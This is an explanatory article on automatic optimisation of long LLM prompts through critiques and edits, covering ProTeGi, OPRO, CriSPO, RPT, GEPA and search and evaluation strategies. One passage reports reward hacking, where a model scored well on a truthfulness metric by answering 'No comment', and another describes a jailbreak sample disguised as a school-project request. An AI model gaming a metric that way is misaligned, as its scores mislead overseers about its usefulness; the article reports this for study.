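# Automated optimisation of long prompts by LLM critiques and edits

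## What does it mean to optimise a prompt automatically?

Automatic prompt optimisation is the use of software, usually a large language model (LLM), to improve the written instructions given to an LLM. An LLM is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its replies depend mainly on its weights and its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The prompt is the text the model receives at the moment of use. In many applications, the prompt in every conversation begins with a system prompt, which the developer writes and users often never see, followed by the user's message. *Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts* (Hsieh, Si and colleagues, 2023) gives "you are an AI programming assistant" as a typical system prompt, and lists task instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning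 among the other things a good prompt may contain.

Changing the weights means training the model further. Changing the prompt means editing a document, and prompt optimisation hands that editing to a machine.

### A short prompt and a long one

A prompt can be as short as "Is this text hate speech?" Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) began one of their experiments in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* with almost exactly this sentence, plus an answer format and two examples. Organisations that actually moderate comments write much longer prompts. For *SCULPT*, Kumar, Venkata and colleagues (2024) worked at Microsoft with expert-written moderation prompts of 933 to 2,644 words, which sort text into four levels of harm. The hate speech prompt was 1,554 words long.

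Take, as an invented example, a moderation prompt of 1,000 words:

| Part | Words | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 50 | Read one comment and assign one harm level |
| Definitions | 250 | Hate speech, protected group, slur, threat, dehumanising language |
| Harm levels | 300 | No Harm, Low Harm, Moderate Harm and High Harm, with the conditions for each |
| Exceptions | 200 | Abuse quoted in order to report it; a group's own use of a slur; fiction; attacks on ideas and not on people |
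| Worked examples | 170 | Eight comments, each with its correct level and a line of reasoning |
| Answer format | 30 | One of the four labels and nothing else |

The parts of the prompt depend on one another. The conditions for Moderate Harm include any slur against a protected group, so they rely on two of the definitions. But if someone writes that a neighbour shouted a slur at her and the police did nothing, the right label is No Harm, because she is quoting abuse to report it. The exception for reported abuse must therefore override the rule about slurs. One of the eight worked examples shows a case like this.

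With the five-word question, the model has to use its training to decide where all of these lines fall, and the question's writer can't know in advance where it will put them. But an optimiser can discard the five words and start again without losing anything. Doing the same with the long prompt could lose 1,000 words of decisions that somebody made for a reason, which is part of why methods built for short prompts often fail on long ones.

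### Why edit the prompt and not the weights

The most obvious reason to optimise a prompt instead of retraining the model is that many customers have no access to the model's weights. They pay to use the model through an application programming interface (API), a service that accepts text and returns text. Labelled data is often scarce too. Hsieh and colleagues designed their method for people with fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, and sometimes only a hundred, which they consider too few for training but enough to improve a prompt. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds cases where retraining is possible in principle but not in practice, such as medical applications where patient privacy forbids it.

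People can also read and correct an edited prompt, which they can't do with a few billion weights changed by fine-tuning. For example, the head of a moderation team can read the new exceptions, notice that one of them would let threats through, and delete it.

Prompt tuning is a different technique with a confusingly similar name. Before an LLM processes a text, it converts each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers. Prompt tuning learns a soft prompt, which consists of extra vectors that don't correspond to any words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed these vectors in front of the input and kept the model's weights fixed. They adjusted the vectors by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each number would change the model's error. For a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt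 five vectors long has 20,480 numbers to learn. On a benchmark of language understanding, soft prompts of up to 100 vectors did as well at that model size as training all the weights.

Soft prompts take little storage, but training them by backpropagation requires access to the model's internals. *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024) attributes a relative stagnation in soft-prompt research to the spread of closed models. People also can't read the learned vectors. When Lester and colleagues looked up the real words nearest to theirs, they often found the category names they had started from, but nothing else they could interpret. The methods relevant to long written prompts work on text, so "prompt" means text from here on.

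### The objective

The aim is to find the prompt that gives the best answers on examples nobody has tried yet. Let $x$ be an input, such as a comment, and $y$ the correct output, such as "Moderate Harm". Let $M$ be the target model, the LLM whose behaviour the prompt should steer, and let $M(p,x)$ be its answer to $x$ under the prompt $p$. A metric $m$ compares the answer with the correct output and returns a number. The best prompt is

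$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,m(M(p,x),\,y)\,\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs $(x,y)$ that will come up when the prompt is used, and $\arg\max$ gives the $p$ that makes this average largest. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) stated the problem in essentially this form.

If $m$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is simply accuracy. Accuracy can mislead in moderation, where harmless comments may far outnumber the rest and a model that always answered "No Harm" would look excellent. Kumar and colleagues therefore scored their moderation prompts by macro F1. For each harm level, F1 combines two shares: how many of the comments given that label deserved it, and how many of the comments that deserved it received it. The macro version averages the four levels with equal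 weight, so the rare High Harm comments count as much as the common harmless ones. (Strictly speaking F1 is not an average over single examples, but the formula conveys the idea.)

The formula represents the designers' goals only through $m$, so a search will favour prompts that raise $m$ even when they don't serve those goals. In an early example, Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that would make a model's answers more truthful on questions that people often answer with common falsehoods. Some of the instructions they found scored very high by getting the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but rarely useful. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on a metric in a way its designers did not intend.

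No known formula predicts a prompt's score from its wording, so the only way to find the score is to run the prompt. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tried several openings on a set of school mathematics problems with Google's PaLM 2-L model. "Let's think step by step." gave 71.8 per cent accuracy and "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5 per cent. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." gave only 49.4 per cent, even though it combines the other two.

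### Training, validation and test examples

Nobody can average over all future comments, so researchers estimate the average from examples with known answers, which they divide into three separate sets. The optimiser learns from the target model's mistakes on the training examples. The validation examples are used to choose between versions of the prompt. The test examples are used only at the end, to measure how good the chosen prompt is. For each of their moderation tasks, Kumar and colleagues had 242 training, 122 validation and 851 test examples.

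The separation guards against luck. A prompt that is right half of the time in the long run will typically score 4 or 5 points above or below 50 per cent on 122 random comments. Kumar and colleagues allowed each method 384 versions of a prompt. Even if all 384 were equally good, the one with the highest validation score would look several points better than it is, because choosing the highest score selects the luckiest version.

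An optimiser can also overfit to its training examples, meaning that its improvements on them do not carry over to new ones. If the errors include the neighbour's slur, for example, the optimiser may add a rule about neighbours that fixes that comment but helps with almost nothing else. Overfitting happens even with one-sentence prompts. Yang and colleagues report training accuracies that were often 5 to 20 per cent above the test accuracies.

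They nevertheless did without a validation set in most of their experiments, because when they did set one aside, its scores rose and fell with the training scores. If every version of the prompt overfits by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and the best version on the training set is still a good choice. They still needed test examples, because the training score of that version doesn't predict how well it will perform on new examples. It is less clear that this argument holds for long prompts, since a prompt of 1,000 words has far more room for rules about neighbours than a single sentence does.

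### The common loop

*A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) treats prompt design as a search problem, in which a program repeatedly evaluates versions of a prompt and changes them based on the results. In methods that use critiques, one round goes as follows, with figures from the invented moderation prompt.

1. Run: the target model labels 60 training comments under the current prompt.
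2. Score: a program compares its labels with the correct ones and finds 45 right and 15 wrong.
3. Criticise: the optimiser model, an LLM with the job of improving the prompt, receives the prompt together with some of the 15 errors. It writes a critique, for instance that the prompt leaves open whether the exception for quoted abuse outranks the rule about slurs.
4. Edit: the optimiser model writes one or more new versions in response. In one of them the exceptions now begin with the sentence "These override the harm levels above." Each version is a candidate prompt.
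5. Select: the program scores the candidates on validation comments, keeps the best, and starts the next round from those.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when new candidates no longer score higher. It does not change the target model's weights.

One LLM can fill both roles, which Yang and colleagues call the "scorer" and the "optimizer". They had PaLM 2-L improve prompts for itself in one experiment and paired different models in others. ProTeGi, by Pryzant and colleagues, is the best-known early version of the loop with written critiques. By late 2025, text-prompt optimisers were numerous and similar enough for Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025) to put several into one open-source package, *promptolution*. The package returns an ordinary prompt that people can paste into whatever system they already use.

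### Two early methods without critiques

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a method by Zhou and colleagues, gives an LLM a few inputs with their correct outputs and prompts it to guess what instruction could have produced those outputs. APE collects about 50 guesses, runs each one on the target model, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Optionally, the LLM then paraphrases these instructions, and APE scores and selects from the paraphrases in the same way.

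On 24 simple language tasks, such as forming plurals, APE's instructions did as well as human-written ones or better on every task. With OpenAI's InstructGPT as the target model, the average over the middle half of the scores was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human prompts. The paraphrasing contributed little. It raised the general quality of the pool, but the best instruction tended to stay the same, and the pool stopped improving after about three rounds. Zhou and colleagues left the stage out by default. The small benefit is not very surprising, because paraphrasing isn't aimed at fixing any particular fault in a prompt. For example, one could reword the moderation prompt's rule about slurs many times without stating that the exception for quoted abuse comes first.

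Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), which Yang and colleagues introduced, guides the optimiser model with the scores of earlier instructions. At each step the model receives the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, along with three sample problems. It then writes eight new instructions intended to score higher. On the school mathematics problems, OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", which reached a test accuracy of 80.2 per cent, against 71.8 for the best human-written opening. The record of scores helps the search. When the optimiser model had to write 50 instructions in one go, none beat the starting sentence, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8 on the test set. Within a few steps of eight instructions each, OPRO had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3.

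Such sentences are easy to read, but that does not explain why they work, and they may not work with other models. APE had earlier produced an opening that starts "Let's work this out in a step by step way". With InstructGPT, it scored 43.0 per cent on the same kind of mathematics problems, compared with 40.7 per cent for "Let's think step by step." When Yang and colleagues tried both on PaLM 2-L, APE's sentence scored 13 points lower. The target model is therefore part of the objective, and the best prompt for one model may not be good for another.

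Neither method includes a step for diagnosing errors. OPRO shows its optimiser model that one instruction scored 61 and another 63, but not why. Yang and colleagues tried replacing the randomly chosen sample problems with ones that earlier instructions had failed on, and the results were about the same. They concluded that the failures alone did not give the optimiser model enough information to identify the cause of a wrong answer. Critique-based methods add the missing step by having the optimiser model state a cause in words before it changes the prompt.

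## How does a model turn errors into a critique and an edit?

ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients) uses three short requests to an LLM to turn errors into new prompts, and many later critique-based optimisers descend from it. Pryzant and colleagues wrote each request as a template, and a program fills its blanks with the current prompt, some errors or a critique. The three templates total little more than a hundred words and were the same for every task.

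### The three templates

A round starts with 64 training examples chosen at random. The target model answers them using the current prompt, and the program puts the wrong answers into groups of four.

The first template produces the critiques. It explains that somebody is trying to write a classifier prompt, includes the current prompt and one group of errors, and instructs the optimiser model to give four reasons why the prompt could have led to those errors. Each reason counts as a separate critique.

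The second template produces the edits, one critique at a time. It gives the optimiser model the prompt and the errors again, states the critique as the problem with the prompt, and instructs the model to write an improved version. The model's critique was only a guess at what could have gone wrong, but this template presents it as an established fact. ProTeGi has no step that checks the guess, whereas *SAGE* (2026), a much later system, does. In SAGE, one LLM agent proposes error patterns, with counts and the examples that show them, and another agent, the Investigator, looks for evidence that a proposed pattern is real.

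The third template comes from APE, the paraphrasing method of Zhou and colleagues. It contains an edited prompt and a request to reword it without changing its meaning.

Suppose the current prompt gets 16 of the 64 examples wrong, which makes four groups. One expansion then produces the following:

| Stage | From one group of 4 errors | From all 16 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | 4 | 16 |
| Edited prompts, one per critique | 4 | 16 |
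| Paraphrases, two per edited prompt | 8 | 32 |
| Candidate prompts (edits and paraphrases) | 12 | 48 |

Scoring all 48 candidates would cost too much, so ProTeGi keeps 8 at random and discards the rest untested. A selection step then scores those 8 and carries the best four prompts into the next round. Each critique produces only three candidates, one edit and two paraphrases, and the chance that at least one of them is kept is about 43 per cent. On average, therefore, more than half of the critiques in this example never influence a prompt that the program tests.

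### Why "textual gradient"

When developers train a model's weights, they compute a gradient, which measures how fast the error would rise if each weight increased. They then move the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Pryzant and colleagues call a critique a gradient because it describes what makes the prompt worse, and they call the edit a step in the "opposite semantic direction". For example, if the critique is that the prompt ignores sarcasm, the edit should make the prompt address sarcasm.

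In ProTeGi, "gradient" is an analogy, and the paper puts the word in quotation marks. A numerical gradient is derived from the error by calculus, whereas a critique is text the optimiser model writes after reading the errors, and it may be wrong. Training also has a step size, which controls how far the weights move. ProTeGi has no such control, so the optimiser model may change one word or replace the whole prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the analogy holds and concluded that it is flawed.

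### What happened to three critiques

The hate speech experiment started from the question "Is the following text hate speech?" In one error, the target model answered Yes for an angry comment whose correct label was No. The comment was apparently about the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch. Its writer complained that the attacker would get at most 27 years in prison and asked whether this was because Muslim lives don't matter.

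According to the critique, the prompt assumed that hate speech is always explicit and easy to identify, while this comment was sarcastic and indirect. The starting prompt makes no such assumption, since it doesn't describe what hate speech looks like. But the critique does identify what makes the comment difficult. The question in the edited prompt is whether the text "targets a group of people" because of a personal trait such as religion or gender, with no mention of sarcasm or indirectness. Pryzant and colleagues remark that the model ignored the critique here and redefined hate speech from its own knowledge. The new prompt may still be better than the old one, because the comment defends Muslims and does not target them, but little of that improvement would come from the critique.

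In the jailbreak experiment, the edit did follow the critique, but the result was worse. A jailbreak is an attempt to get an AI system to break its own rules, and the starting prompt told the target model to detect attempts "to break through an AI system's protections". One message requested a list of common child grooming techniques for a school project. The people who labelled the data counted this as a jailbreak, but the target model did not. The optimiser model wrote that the prompt was "too narrowly focused on detecting jailbreak attacks", even though detecting them was the task. A useful critique would have been that a request for harmful material under an innocent pretext also counts as a jailbreak. The edited prompt instead tells the target model to classify whether a message is related to child grooming, which would handle this message correctly but miss nearly every other jailbreak.

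A third example comes from a task about false public statements. The target model had wrongly classified as true a senator's claim that small businesses were closing in record numbers, and the critique was that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible bias. The edited prompt mentions bias, but it also reverses the labels, so a target model that followed it perfectly would get every answer wrong. The old prompt used Yes for a lie and No for anything else, while the new one uses Yes for a true statement and No for a false one.

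ProTeGi can still work despite these problems, because the selection step should throw out a prompt that swaps the labels or detects the wrong thing. But the critique and edit steps only propose prompts, so the method depends on testing them.

### How well ProTeGi worked

Pryzant and colleagues tried the method on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting jailbreaks, hate speech, false statements and Arabic sarcasm. They used a January 2023 version of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with 50 development and 150 test examples per task, and averaged the results over three trials. After six rounds, the F1 score was on average 15.3 per cent higher than the starting prompt's.

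That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Engineers had written the starting prompts in one quick pass, so there was plenty to improve. The reported score is also the highest test score among the final prompts, and a user choosing among them without test answers will sometimes pick a worse one.

The comparison with paraphrasing is more informative about the critiques. ProTeGi beat an APE-style search, which rewords prompts without diagnosing errors, by 3.9 per cent on average when both had the same number of candidates. In a larger experiment with 12 trials and a small testing budget, ProTeGi's accuracy was 81 per cent on jailbreaks, against 76 for paraphrasing. On the other three tasks it led by only one or two points. The gap may be largest on jailbreaks because the task was new in early 2023, so the model had less of its own knowledge to use.

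Letting a model decide how to use its errors worked less well. AutoGPT, an open-source agent, received the same number of examples and errors for six rounds, but its edits made the jailbreak and sarcasm prompts worse.

ProTeGi's test scores peaked at around three rounds on all four tasks. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that later rounds overfit to the training examples, or that the search got stuck near a prompt that no small change could improve.

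### Critiques where no answer is simply wrong

ProTeGi starts from a list of wrong answers, but a summary of a conversation is rarely clearly right or wrong. Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. A score of 33 out of 100 doesn't show whether the summary was too long, too formal or about the wrong events.

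He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CriSPO*, designed a critique for this situation. The optimiser model receives the current prompt and ten examples, each with the input, the target model's output and the reference. It works through four tasks in a single reply:

1. Choose several aspects on which to compare outputs with references, such as length, style, or whether key details are missing.
2. Describe the difference on each aspect.
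3. Find the phrases in the prompt that could have caused each difference.
4. Suggest changes that would help on all the examples and not just on one.

CriSPO bases each edit on several earlier prompts, whereas ProTeGi writes each new prompt in response to a single critique. CriSPO extends OPRO, which shows the optimiser model its best earlier prompts and their scores, by adding each prompt's critique and suggestions. The optimiser model compares the high-scoring prompts with the low-scoring ones, lists what would have improved them, and then writes a new prompt.

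The extended version of *CriSPO* (2024) gives an example in which the target model summarises a conversation. Tegan tells her friend Valentia that Paul's brother has sent her a friend request, and Valentia advises her to ignore it. With a prompt that only requested a summary, the model wrote four sentences and scored 33.3. According to the critique, the summaries were too long, included unimportant details and left out some key ones. The next prompt specified one or two sentences about the main people and events, and the score rose to 42.1. After another critique and edit, the model wrote a single 19-word sentence and scored 75.6.

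These scores are for one conversation that the optimiser had trained on. The final prompt's examples of important plot points, "who will borrow a dress or who has an interview", have nothing to do with Tegan and presumably come from other training conversations. The best prompt that *CriSPO* found for a set of factual questions has a stranger flaw. The target model has to write an answer and then "compare your answer to the gold below". The gold answer is the reference, which only the optimiser model sees, but the optimiser model wrote the prompt as if the target model could see it too.

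He and colleagues still got good results when they tested CriSPO on four summarisation datasets with four target models. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the average ROUGE-1 score was 38.3 for carefully hand-written prompts, 42.2 for OPRO and 46.8 for CriSPO. With the other three models, CriSPO's average was 3.0 to 4.3 points higher than OPRO's. Three people also rated summaries of 20 conversations without knowing which method had produced them. CriSPO scored 0.63, OPRO 0.59 and the hand-written prompt 0.58, but 20 conversations are too few to separate such close scores.

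To find out what the critiques contributed, they removed or changed parts of the method on one dataset, with three runs of each version:

| Version of CriSPO | Average ROUGE-1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with aspects chosen by the optimiser model | 44.4 | 1.9 |
| Aspects chosen by the researchers | 44.5 | 0.7 |
| General critique without aspects | 41.1 | 0.9 |
| No critique | 42.8 | 0.8 |
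| No critique and no comparison of earlier prompts | 37.4 | 3.4 |

The general critique did no better than no critique, which He et al. attribute to its lack of specific suggestions. Vague critiques don't seem to help, though three runs per version are too few to conclude that they do harm. The last two rows show that without critiques, the optimiser model could still work out much of what was wrong by comparing good prompts with bad ones. The score collapsed only when it lost that comparison too.

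Critiques written from ten examples also led to clearly better prompts than critiques written from one or five. The method is slow because it takes 100 steps and has to score every new prompt on 50 to 200 training examples. With long inputs, one optimisation took up to two days.

### Diagnosing the whole training set

The child grooming prompt shows what can go wrong when an optimiser works from only a few errors. A critique based on four errors can't show how common a fault is. A fault that causes one error in ten will be missing from about two thirds of groups of four. When it does appear, it will usually appear only once, so it will look no more common than a one-off case or a mislabelled example.

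One remedy is to sort all the errors before changing the prompt. In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026), the target model attempts every problem several times. For each failure, the optimiser model finds where the reasoning first goes wrong and assigns the case to a category. The program drops any category that occurs in only one problem. The optimiser model then writes advice for the most frequent categories and appends it to the prompt. The procedure runs only once.

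On six reasoning benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the target model, the single pass reached an average accuracy of 69.1 per cent, compared with 66.1 for the starting prompt and 67.7 for GEPA, a popular optimiser that repeatedly critiques small batches of errors. The single pass used about 2.3 million tokens (the pieces of words that an LLM reads and writes), and GEPA used 6.5 million.

In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the number of errors more directly. Their optimiser also groups errors into patterns, and they varied only how many errors it received. On tweet sentiment, accuracy was 71.0 per cent with 3 errors, 69.8 with 8, 72.6 with 15 and 74.8 with all of them. Using every error gave the highest accuracy, but each figure has a margin of nearly four points either way, so chance could account for the differences.

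Reflective Prompt Tuning (RPT), which Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, diagnoses the whole set again in every round. The optimiser model can call a function, meaning a program that it starts by name and whose output it then reads. The function does the following:

1. It runs the target model on the entire optimisation set, which had between 123 and 500 examples, and records each answer with its reasoning and a stated confidence.
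2. For every wrong answer, an LLM critic names up to three failures and cites the part of the reasoning that shows each one. The labels have to be short and free of names and dates, for example "wrong bridge entity", so that similar cases receive similar labels.
3. A clustering program groups the diagnoses into 10 or 20 topics and keeps those that hold more than a tenth of all diagnoses.
4. It returns a report with the scores, the remaining topics and some examples of each.

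The optimiser model reads this report along with those from earlier rounds, so it can check whether a failure persisted despite a previous attempt to fix it. It then revises the prompt or stops. At the end, the prompts are compared on a separate development set to choose which to keep.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested RPT with GPT-4.1 as the target model on three tasks: HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages; competition-style mathematics; and calculations from financial reports. They compared it with GEPA, with MIPRO, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples, and with ACE, which collects lessons in a "playbook" inserted into the prompt. With GPT-5 as the optimiser model, the test scores before and after were:

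| Method | HotPotQA | Mathematics | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | 55.5 → 68.4 | 58.1 → 70.5 | 72.3 → 84.0 |
| ACE | 55.4 → 66.6 | 54.1 → 61.6 | 71.1 → 85.5 |
| GEPA | 46.6 → 64.4 | 40.6 → 46.2 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| MIPRO | 48.8 → 66.8 | 40.7 → 47.6 | 73.5 → 76.5 |

RPT has the best final score on two of the three tasks, but the methods had different starting scores. In mathematics, RPT's starting prompt scored more than ten points higher than the final prompts of GEPA and MIPRO. On HotPotQA, GEPA improved more than RPT but ended lower because it started lower. ACE's starting scores are much closer to RPT's. RPT beats ACE on two tasks and narrowly loses on the third, though the mathematics score is based on only 122 test problems.

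RPT also depends heavily on the optimiser model. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, RPT's gain on the finance task shrank from 11.7 points to 1.7, and ACE overtook it on average. This is probably because the optimiser has to read several reports, work out which earlier edits helped and decide what to change next.

The researchers also examined whether the edits followed from the diagnoses, where ProTeGi's hate speech edit fell short. They sorted the failures and the prompt changes into ten topics each and counted how often each kind of change followed each kind of failure. On HotPotQA, failures to connect facts from different passages tended to precede new rules about connecting facts. On the finance task, many different failures were followed by much the same precautions. These are only associations, because one report lists several failures and one revision often contains several changes.

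Diagnosing every error separately takes many model calls. If the starting prompt gets about 55 per cent of the 300 HotPotQA training questions right, the first round alone requires 300 answers from the target model and around 135 diagnoses. Some errors, mainly in reasoning and calculation, also persisted through many revisions, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues doubt that prompting can fix all of them.

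The HotPotQA prompt began as three general instructions to reason step by step, be concise, and check that the passages support the answer. It grew to several hundred words. Some of the new rules cover reasoning, such as a checklist for following a chain of facts from one passage to the next. Many others cover the form of the answer, because even a correct answer can be marked wrong if its wording differs from the reference. One requires the target model to answer "100" where the passage has "about 100". This rule suits the benchmark, but someone who wanted to know whether the number was exact would be better off with the original prompt.

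## How is the best prompt chosen from many candidates?

Critiques and edits are often wrong, so an optimiser has to test its candidate prompts, and every test example requires a call to the target model. The optimiser has to choose which prompts to edit next and how thoroughly to test each one.

### Greedy search

Greedy search keeps a single current prompt. In each round, the optimiser model writes one or more new versions, the program scores them, and the best one replaces the current prompt if it scores higher. Later edits start from the replacement.

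Suppose the invented moderation prompt gets 30 of 40 validation comments right, and an edit deletes its exception for fiction. The edited prompt gets the only comment from a story wrong, but its new wording happens to correct errors on two borderline comments, so it gets 31 right. A greedy search accepts the edited prompt and derives every later prompt from it. A later critique may restore the exception, but only if another comment from fiction is among the errors.

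*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often greedy search accepts edits that don't help. Small Qwen models solved school mathematics problems while another LLM proposed one edit to the prompt per round. The starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so at least one real improvement was available. Greedy search tested every edit on the same 40 problems and accepted about three per run. On 120 fresh problems, 30 to 42 per cent of the accepted edits brought no improvement, and 10 to 33 per cent lowered accuracy.

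PACE replaces the simple comparison of scores with a stricter test. The program runs the old and new prompts on the same problems and ignores those on which both are right or both are wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new prompt is right, and halves it whenever only the old one is. The new prompt replaces the old one if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins with no losses or ten wins with one loss. A prompt that is no better than the old one has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. In the mathematics experiment, the only change PACE accepted was the removal of the harmful instruction.

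It's less clear that strict tests help when the real improvements are smaller. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) compared several acceptance rules over complete runs, and none reliably beat greedy search. On a question-classification task, runs that used a standard paired test ended 7 to 12 points behind greedy search, because small evaluation sets rarely give enough evidence to confirm a real gain. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt, only 4 to 39 per cent of further rewrites improved on the prompt they started from, but the greedy runs did not steadily decline. In the setting where Hu and Tang most expected a loss, the greedy runs ended 0.6 points below the starting prompt, within the margin of error.

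### Beam search

Beam search protects against a bad choice by keeping several prompts at once. It keeps $b$ prompts (the beam width) and runs for $r$ rounds (the depth). ProTeGi uses $b = 4$ and $r = 6$.

1. Put the starting prompt in the beam.
2. Expand every prompt in the beam into new candidates, in ProTeGi's case through critiques, edits and paraphrases.
3. Score the candidates and keep the best $b$ as the new beam.
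4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has run for $r$ rounds.
5. Return the highest-scoring prompt in the final beam.

*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (Taneja, 2025) runs a small beam search with a width of 2 and a depth of 2. It uses four standard rewrites instead of critiques: lengthen the prompt, shorten it, reorder it, or add examples. The first round produces four candidates and keeps two, and the second produces eight. If the top prompt in the first round scored well by luck, the second round still includes four rewrites of the other one.

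On a reasoning task, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.80 on the five development examples used for scoring, and from 0.20 to 0.50 on the ten test examples. That is two more correct answers on the development set and three more on the test set.

Pryzant and colleagues compared ProTeGi's beam with two simpler searches that had the same total number of calls. One was greedy. The other generated all its candidates in a single round and picked the best. The F1 scores were:

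| Search | Jailbreaks | False statements | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Greedy | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Beam | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Beam search scored highest on every task, but with only 150 test examples, a three-point difference is four or five answers. Reporting the best test score among the final prompts may also have favoured beam search. It ends with four prompts, whereas greedy search normally ends with one, so it had more chances to score well by chance.

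### Sharing out the evaluations

From the second round on, ProTeGi has four prompts in its beam and keeps eight candidates from each, so it must score 32 candidates per round. Testing them all on the 242 training comments that Kumar and colleagues had for each moderation task would take 7,744 calls to the target model. With their 1,554-word hate speech prompt, those calls would send about 12 million words. Pryzant and colleagues instead allowed between 12 and 50 evaluations per candidate, but a run could still take over an hour.

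Giving every candidate the same number of evaluations is wasteful, because a few examples are often enough to show that a prompt is bad. Statisticians study this kind of problem under the name of multi-armed bandits, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate prompt is a machine, and running it on an example is a pull of the lever. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule gives each candidate a priority score:

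$$\text{score} = \text{mean} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}$$

The mean is the candidate's average result so far, $n$ is the number of examples it has run on, $t$ is the current step number, and the logarithm is natural. At each step the program takes the candidate with the highest score, runs it on a few more random examples, and updates its mean and $n$. The second term is large for candidates with few evaluations, because their true quality could be much higher than their mean. The constant $c$ sets the weight of this term.

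Suppose that at step 10, candidate A has a mean score of 0.80 on 50 examples and candidate B has a mean score of 0.74 on 5.

| Candidate | Mean | $n$ | $\sqrt{\log t / n}$ | Score with $c = 2$ | Score with $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 50 | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.74 | 5 | 0.68 | 2.10 | 0.81 |

With $c = 2$ the program tests B next, and with $c = 0.1$ it tests A. Scores can exceed 1 because they are priorities, not accuracies. ProTeGi uses $c = 2$, which Pryzant and colleagues describe as relatively high. If B's mean stayed at 0.74, B would keep receiving evaluations until it had run on about 40 examples. At this setting the rule divides evaluations fairly evenly among similarly good prompts and gives fewer to clearly worse ones.

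On jailbreak detection, ProTeGi scored 0.85 with UCB and 0.77 with equal shares when given 50 evaluations per prompt, and 0.83 and 0.77 when given 25. On false statements, UCB led by 5 and 7 points at these budgets, respectively. This comparison is also limited by the small test sets, where an 8-point gap is 12 answers out of 150. But UCB led in both tasks at both budgets, so chance is a less plausible explanation for its lead than for beam search's lead over greedy search.

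There is a theoretical objection to UCB. Its designers meant it for a gambler who wants to win as much as possible along the way, whereas an optimiser only cares about finding the best prompt by the end. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, therefore recommend methods for the second goal, such as sequential halving. It divides the budget into equal phases and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one. With 32 candidates and 800 evaluations, there are five phases of 160:

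| Phase | Candidates | New evaluations for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 2 | 80 |

The last two candidates get 155 evaluations each, compared with 25 if the evaluations were split equally among all 32. The drawback is that the first round eliminates half of the candidates based on five examples.

Experiments have given conflicting results about which method is better. Shi and colleagues found that halving and a related method beat earlier ways of selecting prompts by 3 to 16 per cent on average. In Pryzant and colleagues' tests of ProTeGi, halving scored 0.80 on jailbreaks with 50 evaluations per prompt, 0.05 below UCB. Still, all four bandit methods they tried did better on both tasks than giving each prompt an equal share of the evaluations.

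### GEPA and the Pareto front

A greedy search can also stall even if it never accepts a bad edit. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows a run that found a better prompt early and then failed to improve it with the rest of its budget. A beam can have a similar problem, since the four prompts it keeps may all be wordings of the same idea. The GEPA method instead keeps prompts that succeed on different examples.

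It first splits the training data into a feedback set, from which it takes errors to criticise, and a validation set (the "Pareto set"), which it uses only for scoring. The pool begins with the starting prompt, scored on every validation example. GEPA then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run the parent on a small batch from the feedback set. Besides a score, the evaluation can return text, such as an error message from a program that failed to run.
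3. Give the optimiser model the prompt, the outputs and this feedback, and have it write a revised prompt, the child.
4. Run the child on the same batch, and discard it unless it scores higher than its parent.
5. If it does, score it on every validation example and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

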